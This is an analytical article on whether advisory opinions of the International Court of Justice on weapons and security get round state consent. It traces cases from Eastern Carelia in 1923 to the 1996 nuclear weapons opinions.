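# Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice on weapons and security: how far they get round state consent

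## How an advisory opinion works and why it needs no state's consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which has sat in The Hague since 1946, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its 15 judges decide contentious cases, which are lawsuits between states, and their judgments bind the states that are parties. They also give advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from UN organs or agencies.

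An advisory opinion needs no state's agreement, whereas a contentious case needs the agreement of the states on both sides. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, has requested advisory opinions on highly disputed matters. *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ*, from United Nations University, lists requests on nuclear weapons (1994), Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory (2003), Kosovo's independence (2008) and climate change (2023), among others.

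As Karin Oellers-Frahm notes in *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions?*, a court can give advisory opinions only if the states that found it expressly confer that power. States did so for the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor in the League of Nations era, which gave 29 judgments and 27 advisory opinions in under 20 years, according to a speech published by the ICJ. By the time of the speech, lawsuits made up over 80 per cent of the present Court's list.

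### How states consent to a lawsuit

Under the consent principle, no state has to submit its disputes to a court without agreeing to do so. The International Court of Justice, in *The Court at a glance*, describes three ways to agree. Two states that already have a dispute can sign a special agreement to bring it to the Court. States can also consent in advance through a treaty, and over 300 treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about their interpretation or application to the Court. Finally, under Article 36 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, a state may declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made the same declaration. Iceland did this in February 2026, bringing the number of such states to 75, according to the American Society of International Law's bulletin *International Law in Brief* (2026). That is about two in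 five of the UN's 193 members, and many declarations include reservations that exclude certain kinds of dispute.

Governments have good reason to avoid all these forms of consent on security matters. A government can simply refuse a special agreement that would let judges decide a question on which it thinks its defence depends. Consent in advance is riskier still, because the government cannot know who will sue or over what. France ended its declaration in January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its own, after the Court had decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for the Contra rebels. Other states keep their declarations but narrow them. Canada did so in August 2023, partly by requiring six months' written notice before anyone sues it, which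 would give it time to narrow the declaration again. Christopher Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards the change as an effective withdrawal.

The remaining way to bring a case is through a treaty clause, often in a treaty about something other than weapons. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, in its entry *International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, notes that states have brought numerous armed conflicts to the Court through treaties on genocide, racial discrimination or terrorism. When Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 for supplying arms to Israel, it relied on both states' declarations and the clause in the Genocide Convention, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. Such a clause covers only its own treaty, so under the Genocide Convention the judges can decide whether a state has broken that convention,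 but not whether its war is lawful. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has no such clause.

The consent principle also protects states that are not parties to a case. Under the Monetary Gold doctrine, named after a 1954 judgment, the Court will not decide a dispute between two consenting states if it would first have to rule on the rights of a third state that has not consented.

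### From the Assembly's vote to the Court's answer

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XIV*), the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court for an opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs and the specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), may ask only if the Assembly has authorised them, and only about questions that arise within the scope of their activities. States cannot ask, so a government that wants an opinion has to win a vote in one of these bodies, and no state has a veto in the Assembly.

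Article 12 of the Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is exercising its functions in that dispute. Israel relied on this rule when the Assembly asked the Court about Israel's wall. As Christoph Priess (2026) explains in *The Settlement of Inter-State Disputes through ICJ Advisory Opinions*, the Court rejected the argument. It held that a request for an opinion is not a recommendation, and it pointed to the two bodies' practice of dealing with the same conflicts in parallel. If the Court had accepted Israel's argument, the Council could have kept many security questions from the Court by continuing to deal with the conflicts behind them.

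The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) describes the steps that followed one request. On 15 December 1994 the General Assembly adopted a resolution asking whether international law permits states "in any circumstance" to use nuclear weapons or to threaten to use them. The UN Secretary-General sent the Court the question and a dossier of documents that might help to answer it. The Court's Registrar, who runs its administration, received the request by fax on 20 December and the next day notified all states entitled to appear. In February 1995 the Court set deadlines in June for written statements and in September for comments on others' statements.

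Twenty-eight states filed statements, and 22 spoke at public hearings between 30 October and 15 November 1995. Japan's delegation included the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States, the United Kingdom and France all used their written statements to urge the Court not to answer. China neither wrote nor spoke, and the Court went ahead without it. No state in such a proceeding is a party: governments come to supply information and argument, and one that stays away loses the chance to persuade the judges without gaining any power to stop them. (Turnout varies a great deal. In the climate proceedings 96 states and eleven international organisations spoke.)

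The judges then deliberate in private. Article 68 of the Court's Statute allows them to apply the rules for lawsuits to advisory work where they fit, so a majority decides, the President has a casting vote in a tie, and any judge may add a separate opinion. The opinion ends with an operative paragraph, a set of numbered conclusions on which the judges vote. The Court delivered its nuclear weapons opinion in open court on 8 July 1996, almost 19 months after the General Assembly voted to request it.

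### Jurisdiction to answer and discretion to decline

People debating these opinions often confuse the Court's jurisdiction to answer, its discretion to decline and the legal force of its answer. A state can lose on both jurisdiction and discretion and still have no duty to obey the opinion.

The Court has jurisdiction only if an authorised body asks for the opinion and the question is a legal one. When the WHO asked about nuclear weapons, the Court found that it lacked jurisdiction because the question fell outside the agency's activities. The General Assembly can meet the requirements much more easily, since Article 10 of the Charter allows it to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and Article 11 specifically mentions disarmament. Some states argued in the nuclear weapons proceedings that even the Assembly may ask only about its own work. The Court did not need to settle this,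 because the Assembly had debated nuclear weapons for decades.

A question counts as legal if judges can answer it by identifying rules, interpreting them and applying them to some conduct. Neither the political stakes nor the motives behind the request change that. The Court quoted one of its earlier opinions, which said that legal advice may be "particularly necessary" where political considerations are prominent. But in its 1950 opinion on South Africa's administration of what is now Namibia, the Court declined to pronounce on "political or moral duties".

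An advisory opinion does not require any state's consent. Article 36 of the Statute makes consent the basis of every lawsuit, but Article 96 of the Charter and Article 65 of the Statute, which govern advisory opinions, do not mention it. Priess adds that an opinion passes between two UN organs, the one that asks and the one that answers, so a state whose conduct is at issue has no role that would let it withhold consent. The Court has taken a similar view since 1950, that it gives its opinion to the organ that asked, as part of its own work for the UN.

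Even when the Court has jurisdiction, it may decline to give an opinion, because it has repeatedly read the words "may give" in Article 65 as leaving it a discretion. It has also held that only "compelling reasons" could justify a refusal, which leaves it very little discretion. In 1996 the Court reported that it had never used this discretion to refuse an opinion, and the later cases that Priess follows up to October 2025 include no such refusal either.

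The objections in the nuclear proceedings give an idea of how hard the test is to meet:

- Several states called the question vague and abstract, with no actual dispute behind it. The Court replied that settling disputes is the purpose of lawsuits, and that it may advise on any legal question, "abstract or otherwise".
- Some complained that the Assembly had not explained what it wanted the opinion for. The Court left that judgment to the Assembly. It added that it would not look at the political history of a request or at how the votes had fallen, so a request that scrapes through counts as much as a unanimous one.
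- There were warnings that an answer could damage disarmament talks. The Court had heard opposite predictions on this and saw no way to choose between them.
- Some states said that the Court would have to make new law. It answered that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", although it conceded that stating the law sometimes means specifying its scope and noting its general trend.

That concession gives critics the most to work with, since the line between specifying a vague rule and extending it is not sharp.

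Lack of consent can still be a ground for refusing a request. The Court accepts in principle that it should not use an opinion to settle a dispute between two states against the will of one of them. In 1923 its predecessor declined a request about Eastern Carelia partly for that reason.

### Why an answer that binds nobody can still matter

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, members undertake to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which they are a party, and if one party does not comply, the other can turn to the Security Council. An advisory opinion has no parties, so no state has undertaken to comply with it. The body that requested the opinion decides what to do next. In May 2026, for example, the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to back the Court's opinion on climate change, as The Straits Times reported in *UN backs world court climate opinion; US among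 few to oppose*. Such a resolution does not bind states either.

An advisory opinion does not directly bind states, but the international law behind it does, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs explains in *What is an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice?* If the Court has read that law correctly, states already had these duties before the opinion was requested. A government that rejects the opinion then has to argue that the judges got the law wrong, which is harder than arguing that it never consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

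An advisory opinion binds no one, but the International Court of Justice can rely on it in a later binding judgment. Some states had questioned whether international law obliged a state not to damage its neighbours' environment. In its 1996 opinion, the Court replied that a general obligation to this effect is "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". In 2010, it cited that sentence as having established the obligation when it gave a binding judgment in a lawsuit between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on a shared river.

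Other tribunals can give an advisory opinion greater legal weight. In 2021 a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, hearing a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, held that the ICJ's opinion on the Chagos Islands had "legal effect" and had in substance resolved the question of British sovereignty there. The United Kingdom had not agreed to the opinion or to the boundary case. Priess criticises the chamber for treating the opinion as if it were binding.

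Lawyers disagree about whether the advisory route gets round the consent principle. Priess argues that it does not. In his view, the principle exists to stop a court from exercising jurisdiction over an unwilling state, and a court exercises jurisdiction only when it makes a binding decision on a state's rights and duties, which an advisory opinion is not. He grants that opinions carry authority, and that this may be the main reason why states resist them, but he thinks a state's wish to avoid an unwelcome legal pronouncement is too vague an interest to justify refusing an answer. Judge Joan Donoghue, dissenting in the Chagos proceedings, saw the procedure becoming "a fall-back mechanism" for cases in which consent is missing. Priess has the stronger formal argument, but the 2021 decision supports Donoghue's practical concern, because a state cannot control what later courts will do with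 an opinion it never wanted.

Even so, an advisory opinion gets round only a state's consent to the Court, not its consent to the rules, and it cannot create a rule where none exists. In its 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case, the Court said that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". Some governments relied on this passage in the nuclear proceedings, while others answered that it concerned possessing weapons, not threatening or using them. The Court did not have to choose between these readings because the nuclear-armed states before it accepted, or did not dispute, that international humanitarian law, the law on how war may be fought, restricted them.

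Governments may also have to agree to a treaty, a withdrawal or a change in military policy after the Court has answered. So for each opinion on weapons or security, the question is whether the advisory route avoids the need for state consent or only postpones it. The route avoids consent if a government changes its conduct because of an opinion it opposed. It only postpones consent if nothing changes until that government signs an agreement it can accept, though the opinion may have changed the terms.

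## When the Court holds back: Eastern Carelia, the Peace Treaties and Western Sahara

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice declined to give an advisory opinion because a state would not submit its dispute. That is the only time either world court has declined for that reason. Whenever a government has cited the 1923 refusal, the present Court has explained why the new case is different. Those explanations gradually produced the modern rule on when a state's lack of consent should keep the judges from answering.

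### Finland's question and Russia's refusal

Eastern Carelia lies between Finland and the White Sea. Finland separated from Russia in 1917, and a war between them ended with the Treaty of Dorpat in October 1920. Finland agreed to withdraw from two Carelian districts, which were to join an autonomous territory within Russia. The Russian delegation also put a declaration into the record of the signing, guaranteeing the Carelians elected representatives, local taxes and the use of their own language in schools and government. Finland soon accused Russia of breaking this promise. The Soviet government replied that Carelia was an internal matter and that Russia had made the declaration only to inform Finland of arrangements already in place.

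Finland took the matter to the League of Nations, which Russia had not joined. The League's Council offered to help if both sides agreed, and Russia declined. The Council could not start its procedures for settling disputes without Russia's consent, so Finland proposed that the Council request an advisory opinion instead (Burton, 2019). In April 1923 the Council asked whether the treaty and the declaration placed Russia under an international obligation to Finland.

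The Soviet foreign commissar, Georgy Chicherin, replied by telegram in June that the proceedings were "without legal value" and refused to take part. He added that his government could not regard the League or the Court as impartial while most League members did not recognise it.

On 23 July the Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) declined to give the opinion, on two grounds, one of which was lack of consent. The judges applied the consent principle to every kind of peaceful settlement, not only to lawsuits. League members had consented in advance by accepting the Covenant, but Russia had not, and it had rejected every approach about Carelia.

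The other ground was the difficulty of getting evidence. Whether the declaration was part of the bargain depended on what the two delegations had agreed at Dorpat, which the judges treated as a question of fact. They might have needed witnesses to settle it, and with Russia absent they doubted they could collect enough material to reach a judicial conclusion.

The majority knew that the Council wanted advice, not a judgment. They thought this made little difference, because the question concerned the main point of the quarrel and answering it would be "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute between the parties". Four of the eleven judges disagreed in a single sentence, without giving reasons.

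The scope of the Eastern Carelia refusal was unclear from the start. It can be read narrowly, as a response to Russia being outside the League and never having accepted its procedures, or broadly, as a rule that no court should advise on the central point of a live dispute unless both sides agree. The judges said they did not need to decide whether questions about pending disputes generally require the parties' consent. Priess therefore describes the broader doctrine as originating in an obiter dictum, a remark on which the decision did not depend.

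A state's absence alone did not prevent the court from giving an opinion either. In 1925 the same court advised on the frontier between Turkey and Iraq although Turkey, also outside the League, sent nobody to the hearings. But Turkey had agreed in the Treaty of Lausanne that the League Council would deal with that frontier.

### The Peace Treaties: a duty declared and a commission that never met

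The present Court faced the problem in 1950. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had promised in their peace treaties after the Second World War to respect human rights, and several of the Allies accused them of breaking that promise. Under the treaties, if negotiations and three Allied heads of mission failed to resolve a dispute, either side could take it to a commission with one member from each side and a third chosen jointly. If the two sides could not agree on the third within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. The three governments denied that any dispute existed and refused to name their commissioners.

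In October 1949 the General Assembly put four questions to the Court. The first two were whether the diplomatic exchanges showed disputes that fell under these clauses, and whether the three governments had to appoint commissioners. If the Court said yes and the governments still had not appointed them 30 days later, the third question was whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member, and the fourth was whether the resulting two-member commission could give a binding decision.

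Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania objected that no court may take up a legal question pending between states without their consent. In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950), the International Court of Justice replied that this confused lawsuits with advisory opinions. Because an opinion is only advice to the UN organ that asks for it, no state, "whether a Member of the United Nations or not", can prevent it. The quoted phrase covered the three objecting states, which did not join the UN until 1955. Like Russia in 1923, they had never accepted the membership obligations of the organisation that was asking.

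The International Court of Justice did not overrule the 1923 refusal in Eastern Carelia, but it found these circumstances "profoundly different". The Assembly was asking only whether a procedure for settling disputes applied. The Court would not consider whether the governments had violated human rights, which was for the commissions to decide. On 30 March 1950 it answered yes to the first two questions, by eleven votes to three. Priess counts a fourth judge, Azevedo, as agreeing with the objections.

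The Court's distinction is sound for the human rights charges. It is less convincing on procedure, because the governments had denied that a dispute existed and that they had to appoint anyone, and the Court advised against them on both points.

None of the three governments had followed the advice and appointed a commissioner when the 30 days ran out, so the Court took up the question about the Secretary-General. It answered in July, by eleven votes to two, that he could not appoint the third member (*Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)*, 1950).

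The Secretary-General's power to appoint a third commissioner came only from the peace treaties, which granted it for cases where the two sides could not agree on a person. The treaties did not cover a government that refused to take part at all. An appointment would also have produced a commission of two, which could decide only unanimously, whereas the treaties called for majority decisions by three. The Court confirmed that the refusal broke the treaties and made the governments internationally responsible. But it said that a breach did not enlarge the Secretary-General's powers, and that its own duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

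Judge Read, dissenting, would have allowed the appointment. Some had warned the Court that a negative answer would endanger the many arbitration clauses drafted on the same model. The majority replied that a few treaties do cover a party's refusal to appoint its commissioner, which suggests that their drafters knew interpretation could not fill the gap.

The General Assembly therefore had an authoritative statement that three governments were breaking their treaties, but it still had no commission to hear the complaints. The advisory route had got round the governments' objection to the Court, but the treaty procedure still needed their cooperation, which the Court said they owed.

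### Namibia and the purpose of the request

South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In 1970 the Security Council declared its continued presence illegal and asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states. None of the Council's permanent members used their veto to block the request.

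South Africa relied on Eastern Carelia to argue that the Court should decline the question because it concerned an existing dispute between South Africa and other states. The Court disagreed in 1971. South Africa belonged to the UN and so had accepted the Charter, which lets the Security Council ask for opinions. Unlike Russia in Eastern Carelia, it had also taken part in the written and oral proceedings and argued the substance. The Court also denied that the request was about a dispute between states, because the Council wanted legal advice on the effects of its own decisions.

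Priess identifies the object and purpose of the request as the centre of the Court's reasoning. Relying on them became a very effective answer to consent objections. A UN organ can nearly always say that it wants advice for its own work, so if that were enough by itself, almost no objection could succeed.

The 1971 opinion also weakened the argument from missing evidence. The Court said that a question is still a legal one even if it involves disputed facts, and that a court must normally make findings on such facts before it can rule on the law.

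### Western Sahara and the circumvention test

The advisory request that most closely paralleled an attempted lawsuit came in 1974. Spain still ruled Western Sahara, which Morocco and Mauritania claimed. On 17 September King Hassan II of Morocco proposed that he and Spain jointly ask the Court whether the territory had belonged to anyone when Spain colonised it. His foreign minister sent the proposal to Madrid six days later, and Spain did not reply. On 13 December the General Assembly requested an advisory opinion on whether the territory had been *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, and, if not, what its legal ties had been with Morocco and "the Mauritanian entity".

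Spain abstained in the vote. It had told the Assembly that it would support a request if the questions also covered the territory's present situation. Before the Court, it argued that Morocco was using the advisory procedure to get a ruling that Spain had refused to let it seek in a lawsuit. Spain warned that if the Court allowed this, a majority in a political body could impose compulsory jurisdiction on any state.

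The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on Western Sahara* (1975) contains the test that later objectors have had to meet. The Court accepted that neither Spain's abstention nor its participation in the proceedings amounted to consent. It held that lack of consent does not take away its power to give an opinion, but can bear on whether giving one is proper. Without consent, an answer may be incompatible with the Court's judicial character, for example if a reply "would have the effect of circumventing" the consent principle.

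Spain failed to show that this was such a case, for several reasons:

- By joining the UN, Spain had accepted the Charter and the Statute and so had consented in general to the Court's advisory role. The Court now called Russia's position outside the League a "decisive reason" for the 1923 refusal. This fits the narrow reading of that case, but it does not account for 1950, when the Court had answered over the protests of three non-members.
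- The controversy had arisen in the General Assembly, during its work on decolonisation, and not independently between Spain and Morocco. The Court traced it back to exchanges at the UN from 1958 onwards, and held that Morocco's letter of 1974 had not detached it from that setting.
- The Assembly's questions were not the ones that Morocco had proposed. They brought in Mauritania's competing claim and placed both claims within the principles of decolonisation.
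- The Assembly did not want the opinion in order to settle a dispute between two states. It had asked Spain to postpone a referendum in the territory and wanted help in choosing its next steps.
- The answer would concern Morocco's rights at the time of colonisation, and would leave Spain's current rights as administering power untouched.

Spain also claimed that the Court lacked the facts, since in advisory proceedings no party has to supply evidence and the usual rules on the burden of proof hardly apply. The Court replied that Russia's absence in 1923 had mattered only because it left the judges short of material. The question was therefore whether the judges now had enough information to reach a judicial conclusion on the relevant disputed facts. They did, because Spain alone had submitted eight volumes of documents, and Morocco and Mauritania had sent their own. A government therefore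 cannot count on stopping the Court by staying away, but its absence can still create a serious difficulty if it alone holds the decisive facts, as a government often does about its weapons. The General Assembly can reduce that risk by asking about the law in general terms, as it did about nuclear weapons in 1994.

### A judge for Morocco

One procedural decision in the Western Sahara case is hard to reconcile with the idea that advisory opinions have nothing to do with disputes. In a lawsuit, a party with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose a judge ad hoc, who sits for that case only. The Court's rules extend this right to advisory proceedings if the request concerns "a legal question actually pending between two or more States". Morocco and Mauritania applied to choose a judge ad hoc in March 1975; Spain already had a judge of its nationality on the Court.

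In May the Court found that there appeared to be a legal dispute between Morocco and Spain over the territory, and that the Assembly's questions might be connected with it. Morocco could therefore choose a judge, and it named Alphonse Boni, president of the Supreme Court of the Ivory Coast. The Court saw no legal dispute between Mauritania and Spain, so Mauritania could not choose one. In the Namibia case the Court had refused South Africa's request for such a judge.

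The Court said its order did not prejudge whether it should answer, but in its October opinion it confirmed that a legal controversy existed between a state that wanted an answer and a state that had refused to litigate. So a live dispute between states does not by itself make an opinion improper. The Court's rules cover that situation and give the states concerned some of the procedural protections of a lawsuit, but not the right to refuse the proceedings.

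The opinion gave Morocco little of what it wanted. The Court found that the territory had not been *terra nullius* and that some of its people had owed allegiance to the Moroccan sultan. But it found no tie of territorial sovereignty with Morocco or Mauritania, and nothing that would override the population's right to self-determination. Although Morocco had sought the opinion, King Hassan acted against its substance the same day by announcing a mass march into the territory. Within weeks Spain, which had tried to prevent the opinion, agreed for other reasons to hand over the territory's administration to Morocco and Mauritania.

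### Whether anything is left of the limit

Since 1923 no state has persuaded the judges to refuse an opinion for lack of consent. By 1996 the present Court had never used its discretion to refuse an opinion, though that year it turned down the WHO's request because it lacked jurisdiction. It made no discretionary refusal in the later cases that Priess analyses either, up to the 2024 opinion on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court rejected the consent objection over Israel's wall in 2004 and over the Chagos Islands in 2019. Priess thinks that by 2024 it was paying only lip service to the consent doctrine.

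He breaks the doctrine into three elements: a bilateral dispute, a lack of consent, and the use of the advisory procedure to settle the dispute. Objections usually fail on the third, as in Western Sahara. Spain had a dispute with Morocco and had not consented, but the Court held that the Assembly was asking for guidance, not a settlement. The third element depends largely on how the Assembly describes its purpose, and the sponsoring states write that description.

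Scholars disagree about whether the Court would have to refuse if all three elements were present, or would only be allowed to. Priess distinguishes a discretionalist school, a "school of denial" that rejects true discretion, and an eclecticist school. Burton argues that the Court has the power, but no duty, to decline a request about a bilateral dispute when a state does not consent. On that view, the Court could still answer even if an objecting state proved its whole case. The 1975 opinion is ambiguous, because the Court spoke of its discretion but also of considerations that "should oblige the Court to refuse". If an answer would be incompatible with the Court's judicial character, it is difficult to see how the judges could be free to give it.

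Those who want a stricter limit rely on the Court's finding that its opinion would not change Spain's present rights. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of a Jewish lawyers' association, uses this finding to argue against an opinion on Israel's conduct without Israel's consent. The article argues that the Court could answer in 1975 because the issue was historical and Spain's current position was safe, so it should decline a question about a state's existing rights. It also cites Judge Donoghue's dissent over Chagos. This reading has support in the text, but the finding was one of several reasons for answering, and the Court did not make it a condition. In its Namibia opinion, the Court had already advised on South Africa's present right to remain in a territory.

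The limit would be most likely to apply to a dispute that arose entirely between two governments, that the UN had never discussed, and that came to the Court only after one of them had refused to litigate. Few weapons or security questions fit that description. The General Assembly has debated disarmament and most major conflicts for decades, and a request about duties that all states share would not put a bilateral dispute before the Court.

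## The two requests on nuclear weapons, 1993–1996

The question about nuclear weapons concerned every state, so governments that did not want the Court to answer it could not dismiss it as a dispute between two states and had to object on other grounds. They objected to two requests, one from the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, and the other from the UN General Assembly. On 8 July 1996 the Court declined the WHO's request and answered the General Assembly's.

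### The World Court Project

Both requests came out of the World Court Project, a campaign by doctors, lawyers and peace groups. Dewes and Green (1999), in *The World Court Project*, trace it to Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand magistrate. Both writers sat on the campaign's steering committee, so theirs is an insiders' account. Evans wrote open letters urging the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand to sponsor a UN resolution asking for an opinion. Australia rejected the idea, and New Zealand considered it but declined in 1989 because its anti-nuclear law had already strained relations with its Western allies, it did not want to challenge their defence policies alone, and it was seeking a seat on the Security Council.

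Evans and his supporters had more success with international organisations, three of which launched the project in Geneva in May 1992: International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms, and the International Peace Bureau. Zimbabwe, which then chaired the Non-Aligned Movement of about 110 mostly developing states, was the first government to announce its support. By 1994 more than 700 organisations had endorsed the project. Campaigners also collected millions of signed "Declarations of Public Conscience". They took the idea from the Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war that invokes the public conscience in cases the treaties don't cover.

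The doctors took the question to the WHO but failed in May 1992, when their resolution was not on the agenda. They spent the next year visiting health ministers and diplomatic missions. Twenty-two states co-sponsored the new text, led by the health ministers of Zambia, Mexico, Tonga and Vanuatu. Western governments lobbied hard against it, so the sponsors obtained a secret ballot, which let delegations vote without their allies or donors knowing how. On 14 May 1993 the World Health Assembly voted by 73 to 40, with 10 abstentions, to ask whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution, given the effects on health and the environment.

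Opponents of the WHO request had argued that the General Assembly was the right place for the question, so the campaign took it there too. The Non-Aligned Movement's text, introduced in autumn 1993, covered the threat as well as the use of nuclear weapons, which put nuclear deterrence in question. According to Dewes and Green, the United States, the United Kingdom and France sent delegations to many of the movement's capitals and threatened to cut trade and aid. On 19 November Indonesia, the movement's new chair, announced that it had deferred the resolution. Zimbabwe persuaded the movement's foreign ministers to revive it in June 1994 and, this time, to insist on a vote. Opponents in the General Assembly narrowly failed to block action on it and to delete the word "urgently". The Assembly adopted it as resolution 49/75 K, by 78 votes to 43.

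Most of the evidence for the threats comes from the campaign's side. But Malaysia's UN ambassador told the judges at a public hearing that the negative votes and abstentions reflected "extremely heavy lobbying of the nuclear weapon States", and that the pressure was continuing. Colombia and Guyana had dropped out of the hearings the day before he spoke. *30 Years Later* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026), a participant's account, also lists Nauru as having withdrawn and attributes all three withdrawals to pressure. The International Court of Justice recorded only that Nauru had asked to withdraw its written comments on other states' arguments, and gave no reason.

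### Why the Court turned the WHO away

In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found that the WHO's question was a legal one and that the WHO's 1948 agreement with the UN authorised it to ask for advisory opinions.

The WHO's request failed because the question fell outside the scope of its activities. Article 2 of the WHO Constitution lists 22 functions, and none refers to the legality of activities that endanger health. The Court accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures against them, but held that this work does not depend on whether using the weapons is lawful.

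The WHO's best argument was that preventing the use of nuclear weapons required clarity about the law, and that prevention was the only useful measure because, as its assembly had recognised, no health service could do much for the victims of even a single weapon. The judges replied that the WHO could undertake only the kinds of prevention that fall within its functions. They cited a 1987 report in which the WHO's own experts called for the prevention of nuclear war but said it was not for them to outline the political steps. The experts thought the WHO could help by distributing information about the health consequences.

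The refusal rested on the principle of speciality, under which an international organisation, unlike a state, has only the powers its founders gave it and any implied powers it needs to achieve its objectives. The Court considered that the use of force, arms regulation and disarmament belonged to the UN itself. If an agency only had to show that a weapon could affect its objectives, the limits on specialised agencies would mean very little. That is a convincing reason for the refusal, since war can affect food, labour, aviation and almost any other subject an agency handles.

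The Court's answer about the WHO's own constitution is less convincing. The World Health Assembly had asked, among other things, whether using nuclear weapons would breach that constitution, and an organisation seems well placed to ask what its founding treaty requires of its members. The judges said that the WHO could not seek an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions, which comes close to assuming the point in dispute.

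The Court rejected two other arguments for answering the request. Some argued that a resolution passed by the required majority must be valid, but the Court replied that a correct vote cannot give the organisation a power it lacks. Others noted that the General Assembly had welcomed the WHO's request in resolution 49/75 K. The Court took that as political support, and added that the Assembly could not have intended to disregard the limits in Article 96 of the Charter.

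The Court refused the World Health Organization's request by eleven votes to three. In his dissent, Judge Weeramantry stressed that the Court had never before declined a request, so its reasons had to be compelling (International Court of Justice, 1996). The majority did not apply that test because it applies only once the Court has jurisdiction, and they found that it had none. The refusal did little harm to the campaign for an opinion on nuclear weapons only because the General Assembly had also requested one.

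### Why the General Assembly could ask

The Court found the legality of nuclear weapons irrelevant to the WHO's work, but the subject falls within the General Assembly's. Article 10 of the Charter gives the Assembly general competence, Article 11 gives it a role in disarmament, and Article 13 directs it to encourage "the progressive development of international law and its codification". The Assembly had already used these powers to hold special sessions on disarmament in 1978, 1982 and 1988, and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, debated nuclear weapons every year. *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (United Nations University, 2024) records that the Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons a violation of the Charter and a crime against humanity.

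The Court held that the Assembly was competent to request an opinion even though states were conducting the important disarmament negotiations elsewhere and the Assembly could only make recommendations on the subject. If an organ could ask only about matters on which it can take binding decisions, the Assembly could ask about little beyond the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget and membership.

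### The objections and the Court's replies

The United States set out most of the objections in its written statement, and the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands made similar arguments. According to Peace and Health Blog, Australia told the Court that nuclear weapons were illegal but still asked it not to answer, because it feared a finding that they were lawful.

The objectors called the question vague and abstract. To the extent they meant that no specific dispute lay behind it, the Court's reply is sound, because an advisory opinion does not have to settle a dispute. Spain had complained in 1975 that a question was too close to a live dispute. If having no connection to a dispute were also a defect, the Court could answer very few questions.

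Some states feared that an abstract question would lead the judges to speculate. A small weapon fired at a ship in mid-ocean raises different legal problems from a large one dropped on a city. The Court replied that it did not need to write "scenarios" or evaluate types of weapon and complex technical information, because it would apply the relevant legal rules. That was too confident, because when the judges later failed to give a complete answer on extreme self-defence, one reason they gave was the limited "elements of fact" available to them.

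Some states objected to jurisdiction on the ground that the question was political. Germany's representative argued that it had only a political answer, and that by giving an opinion the Court would "overstep the bounds" of its function. France maintained that only the Security Council could deal with such a matter. The Court answered that political stakes do not make a question any less legal. The nuclear-armed states' own arguments support this, because they asked the Court, if it did reach the substance, to treat nuclear weapons like any other weapons under the law, which is a legal position that judges can accept or reject. The Court's reply shows that judges could answer the question, but it does not settle whether asking them was wise.

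The warning about disarmament talks was one of those practical concerns. The judges expected their opinion to become "an additional element in the negotiations", but declined to choose between opposing predictions of its effect. On this approach the objection can almost never succeed, because some states will always predict the opposite. But the alternative would be worse, since any government engaged in slow negotiations could use them to keep a legal question out of court. States had already extended the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons indefinitely in May 1995, and they opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in September 1996, two months after the opinion. The opinion evidently did not wreck the main negotiation under way at the time, although this is little evidence of its effect on later ones.

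The hardest objection was that the Court would have to make law. The judges rejected this because it assumed that there were no relevant rules to apply. That was a fair answer, since even the nuclear-armed states did not deny that international humanitarian law restricted them. But relevant rules may not settle every case, and the Court acknowledged that whether it could give a complete answer was "an entirely different question". It could therefore take the request without inventing a rule, at the risk that the existing rules would not fully answer it. The General Assembly's role in developing the law may have added to the suspicion of lawmaking. The Court relied on that role to show that the Assembly could ask, although the Court's own task was only to state the existing law.

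### Judge Oda's vote against answering

The International Court of Justice decided by thirteen votes to one to answer the General Assembly's request. The majority included the American, British and French judges, whose governments had all urged the Court to decline. Only Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan voted against.

Oda (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, objected that the Assembly's question was inadequate, that the request came without adequate reasons, and that there was no meaningful consensus behind it among UN members. In light of the Assembly's long and unsuccessful efforts to bring about a convention prohibiting the use of nuclear weapons, he thought the sponsors wanted to advance the elimination of those weapons rather than find out what the law was. He shared that aim but thought it belonged to political negotiations. He saw no real need for an opinion and warned against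 overusing the advisory procedure.

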